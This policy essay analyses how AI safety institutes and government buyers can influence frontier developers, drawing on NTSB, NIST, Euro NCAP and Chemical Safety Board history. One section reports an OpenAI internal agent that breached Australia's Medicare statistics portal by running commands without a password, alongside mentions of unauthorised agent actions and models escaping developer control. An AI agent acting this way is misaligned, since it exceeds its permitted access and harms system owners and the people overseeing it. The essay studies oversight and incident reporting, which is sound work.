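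On the other hand, a regulator that can demand information depends less on trust. The EU AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the law, but it has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show whether developers have become less open. Araujo and colleagues argue that companies cooperate partly because they expect tougher enforcement otherwise. This also suggests that it is useful to have a regulator, at some distance from the institute.

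Setting up two bodies doesn't remove the conflict if everything the adviser learns goes straight to the enforcer. The Tony Blair Institute's paper itself recommends that UK AISI share relevant information with regulators, partly so that they can hold developers to their commitments. A developer would then have nearly as much reason to be guarded with the adviser as with the enforcer.

The law could reduce this problem by specifying what the institute passes on to the regulator. For example, a developer might face no penalty for a fault that it discloses and repairs within 30 days, but the institute would have to report any serious danger that remains. Companies could then discuss ordinary faults freely, and the regulator would still learn about cases where advice had failed. For a country the size of Britain, having a separate regulator and giving the institute a statutory right of access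 seems better than giving one body both jobs.

### States with few specialists

A small state may not have enough people for two bodies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two people in an institute know how to run a test and each has a 25% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that both leave within two years is about 19%. If four people know how to run the test, the chance that all four leave is under 4%. A small state therefore preserves more of *G* by training several people in a few methods than by giving each specialist a different subject.

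A government could also put the institute and the regulator in the same organisation, with separate managers and rules on what passes between them. This gives up some independence but avoids having two public bodies compete for the same few engineers. Staff could also spend a year at a larger institute. Burnham has said he is opening up UK AISI's expertise to other countries, though it is unclear how many foreign specialists the institute could train while keeping up with its own work.

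Much of the testing could happen abroad. A regulator in Singapore could require a developer to submit the results it had already prepared for the EU AI Office. The regulator would then need people who can read those results, notice what is missing and repeat a few tests, which requires a smaller and more stable set of skills than attacking every new model does. The regulator would still need its own specialists for questions that larger countries neglect, such as how safeguards perform in local languages.

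The argument also depends on whether the state could plausibly regulate frontier developers. If developers would rather leave a small country's market than obey its rules, and its government knows this, *p* is close to zero and so is the value of preparing. The country's few specialists would then do more good helping its banking, health and telecoms regulators, which already have powers over the local companies that use the models.

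## Pressure through domestic deployers and government purchasing

A state that can't regulate frontier developers can still set conditions for the organisations that buy from them. These include its own ministries and deployers, which are organisations such as banks and hospitals that use a developer's model in their own products or services. The state usually has plenty of authority over deployers. The institute writes a test or a list of information to request, the buyers make it a condition of purchase, and the developer complies to keep their business.

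For this to reduce catastrophic risk, four premises have to hold:

- The institute produces a test or request that a purchasing officer can use without being an AI expert.
- The buyer insists on it and would really go elsewhere.
- Complying costs the developer less than losing the customer.
- What the developer does to comply makes a catastrophe less likely, and doesn't only protect that buyer.

Government purchasing seems to provide enough leverage to obtain documents and timely notice of incidents, but far too little to delay a release. Governments have hardly tried using it for this purpose. Singapore is well placed to try, but has mostly focused on attracting developers.

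### Contracts, supervisors and permits

A government contract is the simplest route, because a ministry can add conditions to its own purchases without a new law. It can require a test by the institute, ask for the developer's safety documents or set a deadline for reporting incidents, and it can cite a published standard instead of describing the test method itself. But ministries often buy models through a cloud company. Microsoft, for example, sells access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a contract with Microsoft may not bind the developer unless Microsoft passes the conditions on.

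Supervisors of banks, hospitals or telecoms companies can also influence what private buyers require of AI suppliers. A bank supervisor has no authority over a developer in California, but it can expect banks to understand the AI systems they rely on, and the banks then have to get the information from their suppliers. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks and insurers, proposed AI risk guidelines under which financial institutions would keep an inventory of the AI they use, assess how much harm each use could do, and apply controls in proportion, including to systems they buy from others.

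These are mainly risks to a bank and its customers. A bank could manage them well without asking whether its supplier's model helps with biological weapons. An institute could write a short questionnaire on dangerous capabilities and past incidents for every bank to send to its suppliers.

Developers care whether banks trust their technology. Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann said in October 2026 that large banks won't readily deploy powerful agents unless they trust how the technology handles everything from user data to bias, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic致力于在新加坡落地前沿人工智能模型，并与政府签署协议*.

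A state can also attach conditions to offices and data centres. Offices give it little leverage. Five of Anthropic's first 12 job advertisements in Singapore were for sales staff, and the company could presumably do much of that selling from abroad. Data centres give the state more leverage because they need land and electricity and are harder to move. A developer has more to lose once it has built one, but it knows this beforehand and may insist on settling the terms before it builds.

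Australia's memorandum with Anthropic covers both safety research and the company's interest in building data centres and energy systems, as described in w.media's *Australia signs AI MoU with Anthropic, flags data centre investment*. In September 2026 the government was planning a bill on both AI safety standards and data centre construction, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Combining the subjects makes it easier to trade one for the other, in either direction. A government that badly wants the investment may soften its safety rules to get it.

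### What the money can pay for

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $60 billion a year worldwide. The country accounts for 1% of this, or $600 million, and its government for a tenth of that. The government can therefore threaten to withdraw at most $60 million a year in contracts.

| Request | Cost to the developer | Less than $60 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of existing safety documents | $0.2 million | Yes |
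| Notice of serious incidents within 72 hours | $2 million a year | Yes |
| Two weeks of test access for the institute | $3 million | Yes |
| One month's delay of a worldwide release | $250 million | No |

The last figure assumes that the delay puts 5% of one month's revenue at risk. The developer earns $5 billion a month, so that is $250 million.

The $60 million in revenue overstates the developer's loss, because the developer would save the cost of serving the customer. It may also doubt that the government would leave. If half the revenue is profit and the developer sees a one in ten chance of losing the contracts, refusing costs it an expected $3 million. That is more than the $2.2 million combined cost of the documents and incident notices, but less than the cost of those plus test access. If the government had a second supplier ready and this raised the chance to one in two, the expected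 loss would be $15 million, more than the cost of all three.

If regulated companies account for another 30% of the developer's revenue in the country, they and the government together spend $240 million a year, still slightly less than a month's delay would cost. The whole $600 million market is worth well over that cost, but threatening it would take a law, which is a form of regulatory power.

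Some requests take a developer almost no extra work or money to meet a second time, such as a request for test results it has already prepared for the EU AI Office. A small state therefore gets the most from asking for things that a larger government has already obtained.

### Buying together

Five governments like the one in the example would together spend $300 million a year, which is more than the delay would cost the developer. If one of them bought the model anyway, the other four would account for only $240 million and the threat would fail. Every member would be tempted to buy, because its ministries want the new model and would benefit from the other members' caution. If the developer's loss is measured as profit rather than total sales, the group would need nine members.

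Joint purchasing is more promising for requests that developers can easily meet. A common questionnaire would save each state the work of writing its own, and the developer would answer it only once. Small states can organise joint purchasing, as Denmark, Norway and Iceland have done with tenders for hospital medicines.

Several likely buyers already cooperate on technology. In December 2025 Singapore, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United States signed a non-binding declaration on supply chains, including those for frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*. Joint purchasing isn't among the declaration's announced aims, and the group would be an awkward place to organise pressure on American companies because the United States leads it.

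### What a very large buyer can demand

The US government can ask for more than any small state, and its purchases once helped spread NIST's encryption standards. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to add conditions to their contracts for large language models, following President Trump's order against ideological bias in AI. Agencies had to ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails. Political bias has little to do with catastrophe, but an agency could request safety test results in the same way.

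The Pentagon demanded much more from Anthropic in their dispute over autonomous weapons, but even this buyer could not make the developer give up something it considered essential. Buyers can also use their leverage against safeguards, as the Pentagon did in this case.

Other departments mainly wanted to keep the product. The health department's staff had been using Claude under a federal deal that cost $1 and expired on 31 October 2026. *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the department planned to give Anthropic a new contract without competition. Cancelling a $1 deal would have taken hardly any revenue from Anthropic, and a buyer that announces it will consider only one supplier loses much of its bargaining power over the next contract.

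It is hard to find a clear public example from India, Australia or the Gulf states of a purchasing rule that makes an institute's safety test a condition of sale. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model AI clauses for government contracts, which would be an obvious place for such a rule, and the Australian institute could help with its content. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes the institute's first publication, a framework for managing the risks when AI agents from different organisations interact.

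### Singapore's memoranda with developers

Singapore has more to bargain with than its size suggests. More than 1,500 officers at its government technology agency use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the country ranks second of 121 in Claude use relative to population, according to Koh (*Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*, 2026). But the memoranda of understanding it signed with developers in 2026 commit the companies to very little.

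In a memorandum dated 12 June, Microsoft and IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, agreed to do joint research on agents, develop tests (including for safety in several languages) and share findings, TechNode Global reports. They will also write a white paper with Singapore's AI Safety Institute on how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to frontier models for purposes such as safety testing. The announced terms do not require Microsoft to give access to any model.

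Microsoft could be a useful partner for this, even though IMDA doesn't count it among the leading frontier developers. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, explains that Microsoft has its own model and also hosts many others on its cloud. A host is a much bigger customer than Singapore's government. If Microsoft made a safety test a condition for offering a model on its platform, the developer would risk losing sales in many countries at once. The memorandum falls well short of such a requirement.

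Anthropic signed its memorandum in October, when it opened an office in Singapore. The company plans to hold technical exchanges with the country's safety bodies on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety*. It also plans to share research and data, and to offer expertise as Singapore develops its AI rules. That expertise is useful, but Anthropic may itself be subject to the rules.

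The memorandum gives Singapore no priority access to models before their commercial release, as Anthropic's head of policy for the region, Michael Sellitto, said in The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*. So the institute can't count on the memorandum for a chance to find faults before launch. But that week the institute and Anthropic held a training session on evaluating models for experts from government and civil society.

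The two sides also differed on how quickly developers should share information about incidents. The coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, asked developers for "full transparency immediately" when something happens, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*. Sellitto promised to share information "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves the timing to Anthropic. A purchasing contract could instead set a deadline in hours.

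Singapore's other deals have a similar balance. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million in May under a memorandum on applying AI, training talent and making the technology widely available, according to MDDI, the ministry that signed it. Google's partnership with Singapore includes work on safety benchmarks in several languages and a programme to test agents in realistic settings, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment*.

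The government's economic strategy probably explains the soft terms. More than 40 AI companies opened or announced offices in Singapore in 2026, and the state assigns each newcomer an account manager to help it find lawyers and customers, according to The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong*. Singapore is also competing with Hong Kong for banks, and part of its appeal is that Anthropic and OpenAI offer their products in Singapore but not in Hong Kong. Goldman Sachs cut off its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models in April.

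Developers can threaten to leave too, and a financial centre would lose more from a split than the developer would. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, also led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026. A large investor can ask hard questions in private, but it also profits when the company grows quickly.

Anthropic followed the same pattern in South Korea. It opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum with the science ministry on testing models in Korean and sharing information about cyber threats, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity*. These agreements could help the Korean and Singaporean institutes improve their tests, but none is known to have led a developer to change a model.

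### The Medicare portal

The Australian government was already using OpenAI's technology when one of the company's agents broke into a government website in June 2026. In 2025, the Department of Veterans' Affairs had put a search tool on its website that used an OpenAI model (iTnews, *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search*). The break-in is therefore a good case for asking what a contract could have achieved.

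Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the incident, mostly from emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

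OpenAI's security staff had documented the incident by 12 August, while reviewing past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff found the email the following afternoon, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon a minister's staffer had asked whether anyone had involved the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency had been busy fixing the fault, and its officials evidently didn't think they needed the institute in an emergency.

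At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended. Both OpenAI and Anthropic conceded that they choose whether to report such incidents, and said they would welcome a legal duty to report them, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

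Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even before it fully understood an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that OpenAI had just told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI's conduct has changed, but there is no sign that the institute or a buyer caused the change. The scandal in Australia and similar incidents elsewhere probably both contributed, since by 18 September OpenAI had already set itself deadlines for public disclosure.

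### What a contract clause could have changed

An ordinary contract clause would have made no difference, because contracts normally cover faults in what the customer bought, and OpenAI was running this agent for its own purposes. To apply here, the clause would have had to cover any of the developer's systems that entered any government computer without permission.

Suppose such a clause had required OpenAI to tell a named government official within 72 hours of learning about an incident. OpenAI knew by 12 August, so the notice would have arrived by 15 August, at least 26 days before the email did. It would also have gone to someone who was expecting it and could have told the institute the same day. The government could then have closed the portal in August.

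If OpenAI noticed nothing in the 54 days between the breach and 12 August, the clause could not have shortened that delay. A stricter clause requiring live monitoring of every agent with internet access might have done so. OpenAI has since introduced such monitoring itself, so the requirement is evidently manageable. But a ministry would struggle to check what a company does in its internal tests unless the contract also let the institute inspect them.

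Either clause would have been hard to enforce. If OpenAI had reported late, the government could have cancelled a contract such as the one behind the veterans' search tool, but that would probably have hurt the company much less than the headlines did. The clause would have been useful mainly because OpenAI's staff would have known whom to contact and by when. Kwon said they had been trying to work out a standard for their own voluntary conduct, which suggests they might well have followed a clear one.

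A contract could also have imposed a duty that Australian law apparently didn't. According to The Insider's report, government sources told Australian journalists early on that OpenAI was unlikely to have broken the law. Australia has since chosen to legislate, and in November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards and a new regulator, which could penalise companies that don't report incidents quickly or allow independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute would carry out those checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

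The government plans to legislate in 2027. A law has a big advantage over a purchasing clause because it can also cover developers that have no contract with the government.

### Where purchasing has no hold

The Medicare agent was an unreleased system, so no customer had the chance to refuse it. The same would be true of a model that escaped its developer's control during training. Buyers can ask how a developer contains its experiments before they renew a contract for an older model. This gives the company a reason to answer, but little reason to cancel an experiment it expects to be worth billions.

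Purchasing pressure is weaker for open-weight models, because the state has no sale to withhold and the people most likely to misuse the model won't follow purchasing rules. A supervisor can still require a bank to test any model it uses, including one it downloaded for free. But strict conditions on closed models could push some deployers towards open ones, where no supplier has to agree to any conditions.

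Buyers may also value access more than caution. Lee reports that after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, IMDA argued that earlier access would let "trusted partners" strengthen their defences. This is reasonable, since a ministry can use such a model to find holes in its own systems before criminals do. But the more dangerous a model is, the more urgently a government may want it, and the less willing it will be to turn it down. Governments would do better to put their conditions into contracts for the models they already use, and to extend those conditions to later models.

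## What earlier technical agencies achieved without regulatory powers

In other industries, technical bodies without regulatory powers have tried for decades to change how companies behave. They include the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), NIST, the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) and the US Chemical Safety Board. The first three are well known partly because they succeeded, so they can't show how often such bodies succeed. The Chemical Safety Board had much the same powers as the NTSB but failed to get the rule it most wanted.

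| Body | What it could demand | What it published | Who had leverage | Main example of change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Documents, testimony, wreckage | Accident reports, recommendations | Transport regulators, Congress | Automatic braking on US railways | 50 years |
| NIST | Nothing | Standards, guidance | Federal agencies as buyers | A common encryption method | Under 5 years to publish AES |
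| Euro NCAP | Nothing, but it could buy cars | Crash ratings | Car buyers | Safer car designs | 5 months to the first four-star car |
| Chemical Safety Board | Documents, testimony, entry to plants | Accident reports, recommendations | Workplace safety regulator | No national dust rule | Almost 20 years without one |

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, as well as serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can't order an airline or manufacturer to change anything. It is much larger than most AI institutes, though. The NTSB requested $145 million and 445 full-time staff in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), while the US AI centre gets $10 million.

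NTSB investigators collect evidence at the scene, obtain records and interview people. They then work out the probable cause and recommend changes to whoever could prevent a repeat. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives 12 to 24 months as the usual target for finishing an investigation. After a panel came off a Boeing 737 over Oregon in January 2024, the board found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and it issued 19 new recommendations in June 2025.

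Companies help the NTSB investigate accidents because they know their own equipment best. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, they supply specialists and check the factual reports, but they can't send lawyers and don't take part in the analysis or write the final report. They may propose findings, which the board makes public. An AI institute could divide the work the same way when it investigates an incident with a developer.

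Unlike UK AISI, the board doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill. It has no regulatory power, but under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, it can subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the country and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. When Boeing discussed the 737 investigation with journalists in June 2024, the board stopped sharing investigative information with the company and said it would subpoena Boeing to appear at a hearing. UK AISI would risk losing its access if it treated a developer like that.

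The law also makes it harder for the government to ignore the board. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. The Secretary must also give a timetable for whatever the department adopts and reasons for whatever it refuses, and the board publishes the answers. The provision doesn't require companies to reply, though the NTSB asks all recipients, in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, to do so within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent.

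#### How many recommendations people adopt

NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* puts the adoption rate at 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the board has closed. The rate hardly changed between 1988 and 2008, when it ranged from 80.5% to 82.5%, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year*. It leaves out recommendations that are still open. The board has issued more than 15,700, so even if nobody ever adopted any of the open ones, the share would be roughly 68%. (That is only approximate, because the board sometimes counts a recommendation once for each recipient.)

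Both figures are impressive for a body that can't compel anyone, but neither measures how much risk fell. The board itself decides whether a response is acceptable, and some recommendations are cheap to follow. After a seaplane crash killed ten people in 2022, investigators found that a small lock ring was missing. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that the manufacturer changed its maintenance manual so that mechanics replace the ring whenever they disassemble the part. That change could well save lives, but it didn't require a new law or billions of dollars.

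Regulators are harder to persuade. In 2025 the board closed 15 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), nine with an acceptable result and six without. At the end of the year, 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were open with responses the board considered unacceptable. According to a journalism centre's analysis, described in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), the federal railway regulator had acted on just five of 81 recommendations. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the chance that a government will adopt an expensive rule.

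The board also gets some changes without a formal recommendation, and counted 356 of them in 2025. For example, after a light rail vehicle hit the end of the track in Pennsylvania, the operator worked with investigators and cut the approach speed at stations where the track ends from 15 to 5 miles per hour. This resembles an AI institute's private advice to a developer, except that the board names the operator and publishes the change.

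#### Two expensive recommendations

Positive train control slows or stops a train automatically if the driver is going too fast or misses a signal. According to Safety+Health, the NTSB first recommended it in 1970, after a fatal collision in Connecticut the year before. Congress made it mandatory on major railways in 2008, soon after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people. Congress then extended the 2015 deadline twice, Fortune (2023) reports, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020.

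Positive train control automatically slows or stops trains to prevent accidents. The Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* credits the US National Transportation Safety Board with spotting the pattern of preventable accidents, campaigning for the technology and supporting the 2008 law that required it. That is a real contribution, but the law came 38 years after the board's first recommendation, and the railways took another 12 years to comply fully. By then, according to the same paper, the board had investigated 154 accidents that the system could have prevented, which killed 305 people and injured 6,883.

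In the second case, the NTSB has recommended equipment called ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast, since 2008. The FAA still hasn't required it, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

The board's urgent recommendations that March on separating helicopters from planes near the airport got an immediate response from the Secretary of Transportation. Wider reforms moved much more slowly. In July 2026, six months after the board had issued 50 recommendations, its chair complained that the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps" (Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). The head of the FAA said his agency could act on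 the equipment without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers (Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

The board then judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). On 17 November the leaders of the relevant House and Senate committees agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that already broadcast their position. They had not settled the rules for military aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). So even a respected board with subpoena power and a precise recommendation needed almost two more years after a disaster in the capital to get an agreement in principle.

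### NIST's encryption standards and Cybersecurity Framework

The National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, couldn't demand anything from software companies or banks, but it could offer them useful standards. In 1973 it asked for an encryption method that federal agencies could use for sensitive, unclassified data. IBM submitted a design, which the bureau published in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

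Federal agencies had to use the standard when they encrypted such data, so manufacturers knew they would have a large customer. Banks adopted it too, for cash machines and transfers, although the requirement didn't cover them. They needed a method that other banks' equipment would accept, and the government's choice gave them an obvious one to agree on.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) used a 56-bit key, which has about 72 quadrillion possible values. That was a lot to search in 1977, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine it had built for under $250,000 to find a key in 56 hours. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had started looking for a replacement in 1997. It invited cryptographers around the world to submit designs and attack each other's, and in November 2001 it published a Belgian design as the Advanced Encryption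 Standard (AES). AES is now built into browsers, phones and processors.

*The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996–2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) estimates that the standard (AES) produced at least $250 billion in economic benefits over about 20 years. The figure is uncertain because the study was done for NIST and extrapolated from a survey. It is clearer that AES spread far beyond the agencies that had to use it. Federal purchasing gave manufacturers a reason to build AES into their products, and they then had little reason to make a different version for other customers.

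The Cybersecurity Framework of 2014, a guide to managing the risk of cyberattacks, at first spread without a purchasing requirement. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organisations were using it by 2015 and expected this to reach 50% by 2020. Federal agencies did not have to use it until an executive order in May 2017, so that order can't explain the early adoption. But companies can adopt the framework and still be easy to hack, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that most of the federal agencies overseeing critical infrastructure could not determine how widely companies in their sectors used it.

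NIST's history shows a risk for institutes that work with intelligence agencies. In 2013, leaked documents raised suspicions that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in a random number generator that NIST had approved, and NIST advised people to stop using the generator. Cryptographers had pointed out the possible weakness years earlier, which they could do because the design was published. Outsiders couldn't examine an AI institute's classified test in this way.

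### Euro NCAP's crash ratings

Euro NCAP, an association backed by European governments, motoring organisations and consumer groups, crashes new cars and publishes star ratings. It doesn't need a manufacturer's permission, because it can buy and test the same cars that dealers sell to the public.

Euro NCAP published its first results in February 1997, for seven small cars. The Rover 100 received one star out of four for protecting adults, while the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo received three. Manufacturers protested that the tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars, but the Volvo S40 earned four five months later. Rover stopped making the 100 at the end of 1997. Euro NCAP later extended the scale, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars.

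Euro NCAP was one reason that cars improved. Another was the EU's binding crash tests, which took effect for new models in October 1998 and which manufacturers had been preparing for. But Euro NCAP ran its frontal test at 64 km/h, compared with 56 km/h for the EU's. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, Euro NCAP's test involved about 31% more energy. A manufacturer that wanted four stars therefore had to do more than the law required.

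A better rating would be worthless if it didn't reflect what happens on the road, and several researchers have checked this:

- Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, compared the injuries in the two cars involved in the same collision. Cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating when it came to serious and fatal injuries. They found no such relationship for minor injuries.
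- Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010), in *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data*, estimated that the risk of a fatal injury was 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, with a margin of error of 32 percentage points.
- Segui-Gomez, Lopez-Valdes and Frampton (2007), in *An Evaluation of the EuroNCAP Crash Test Safety Ratings in the Real World*, used British crash data and compared the ratings for individual parts of the body with actual injuries. They found a significant relationship only for the pelvis, thigh and knee in frontal crashes.

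Tingvall chaired Euro NCAP for years, so he wasn't a neutral judge. The British study was a harder test of the ratings, because a car can protect people better overall even if its chest score is a poor predictor of chest injuries. On balance, the ratings probably identify safer cars, but they show only roughly how much safer those cars are.

Manufacturers can also design for the test. In 2016 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety repeated a driver-side crash test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had done well in the original test. Only one did well again. Published ratings can produce real improvements that are limited to what the test covers, and the same danger exists when AI developers train models against an institute's published tests.

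### The Chemical Safety Board and combustible dust

The Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents at industrial plants. Congress modelled it on the NTSB and gave it the power to enter plants and subpoena evidence, but no regulatory power. The Secretary of Labor, whose department includes the workplace safety regulator (OSHA), has 180 days to answer the board's recommendations.

Fine dust from sugar, plastic or metal can explode if it hangs in the air near a flame or spark. In 2003 three dust explosions in the United States killed 14 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated them and then looked for a pattern. Its *Combustible Dust Hazard Study* (2006) identified 281 dust fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005, which had killed 119 people and injured 718. The study recommended that OSHA issue a national dust standard for general industry.

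OSHA increased its inspections in 2007 but didn't propose a rule. In February 2008 a dust explosion at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia killed another 14 people. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have forced OSHA to act, but the Senate did not pass it. In 2009 OSHA took the first formal step towards a rule, and in 2017 it dropped the project from its agenda. Almost twenty years after the recommendation, there was still no national standard.

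The board had enough evidence to support a general dust rule. It knew what caused the explosions, had many cases and could point to a rule that seemed to work, since deaths from grain dust explosions had fallen by more than half after OSHA regulated grain handling in 1987. But a general rule would have covered thousands of very different workplaces, and OSHA is slow even when it wants to regulate. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to develop a standard. Also, the people most at risk were workers, who couldn't compare factories the way car buyers compare star ratings for safety.

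The board did have some influence elsewhere. Georgia introduced its own dust rules after the Imperial Sugar disaster, and the private association that writes American fire codes improved its dust standards. These changes may have prevented some explosions, but companies they didn't cover could still ignore the board's advice.

### What the successful cases had in common

The NTSB could subpoena evidence and Euro NCAP could buy the cars it tested, so neither needed a company's consent. NIST didn't need such access, because it was choosing between published cipher designs that anyone could try to break. Failures were also easy to see and attribute. Investigators could usually trace a crash to a particular part or decision, it was clear whose car had failed when a Rover was crushed in a test, and a cryptographer who broke a cipher could prove it.

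All three also had repeated cases to learn from. Accidents let the NTSB check whether the same fault recurred, road crashes let researchers check whether Euro NCAP's ratings matched how well cars protected people, and years of failed attacks on an encryption method gave people confidence in it.

The Chemical Safety Board also met these conditions, but nobody with leverage was willing to use it. OSHA could have made a rule and didn't, just as the FAA could have required ADS-B In but waited for Congress. Those with leverage acted quickly when acting was cheap for them. Choosing a safer car cost a buyer little, and moving helicopters away from an airport was far cheaper than equipping a national fleet. When the change was expensive, they usually followed the advice only after a disaster, much as thalidomide created the demand for a British medicines law.

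### How well AI institutes meet these conditions

#### Access to evidence

An institute can buy access to a released model, as Euro NCAP buys cars. But a developer can update a closed model overnight, recognise the tester's account, or close the account for attempting the misuse that the institute wants to study. Buying access also doesn't help with unreleased models, which caused some of the worst incidents of 2026.

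A subpoena power like the NTSB's would help much more, and it wouldn't require the institute to approve or forbid anything. After the Medicare breach, an Australian institute with this power could have demanded OpenAI's records instead of relying on the company's account. It would still have had trouble enforcing the demand in California.

Aviation has a partial solution to that problem. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation. The country that built the aircraft can send a representative, and other countries are expected to supply relevant information on request. A country with no aircraft industry can therefore investigate the crash of a Boeing or an Airbus. A similar arrangement for AI would be especially valuable to Singapore or Australia, and would be a natural next step after the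 voluntary incident-reporting pilot that Singapore has proposed.

#### Visible and attributable failures

Plane crashes are hard to miss, but Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it. The developer usually holds the logs that connect an action to a model. UK AISI could attribute each of the 19 unauthorised actions in its July accident because it ran the tests and had the records.

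A biological attack would be harder still to attribute. The attacker may have used several models, textbooks and help from other people, and an open-weight model running on a private computer may leave no record with anyone else. Even after a catastrophe, investigators might be unable to tell which developer's safeguards had failed, or whether a safeguard would have made any difference.

#### Repeated cases

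The analogy is weakest here. The 154 train accidents killed an average of about two people each. That was a terrible way to learn, but the country could survive it and use the accumulated evidence to pass a law. If the first AI catastrophe kills millions of people, a thorough report with 50 recommendations will come too late to save them.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose developers have released 50 frontier models, none has caused a catastrophe, and each carried the same independent risk, *r*. The chance of seeing no catastrophe is (1 − *r*)^50. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 5.8%, so the record can't rule out a risk that high per model at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take about 1,000 releases without a catastrophe to lower that limit to 0.3%. The real risk also varies between models, because later ones are more capable.

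For the same reason, nobody can validate the most important AI tests the way researchers validated crash ratings. Lie and Tingvall could compare star ratings with injuries five years after the first results, but AI institutes have no set of AI-assisted biological attacks to compare with their scores. They have to rely on expert judgement, laboratory studies and smaller failures, which is reasonable but leaves much more room for error.

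#### An actor with leverage

AI institutes resemble the Chemical Safety Board more than Euro NCAP because they can't count on others to act on their findings. The EU AI Office and the US government have leverage over AI companies, but nobody knows whether they would use it on an institute's advice when doing so has serious downsides. Ordinary customers are unlikely to press AI companies for safeguards the way car buyers pressed carmakers, because a driver benefits personally from a five-star car, while most of the benefit of a safeguard against biological weapons goes to people who aren't customers.

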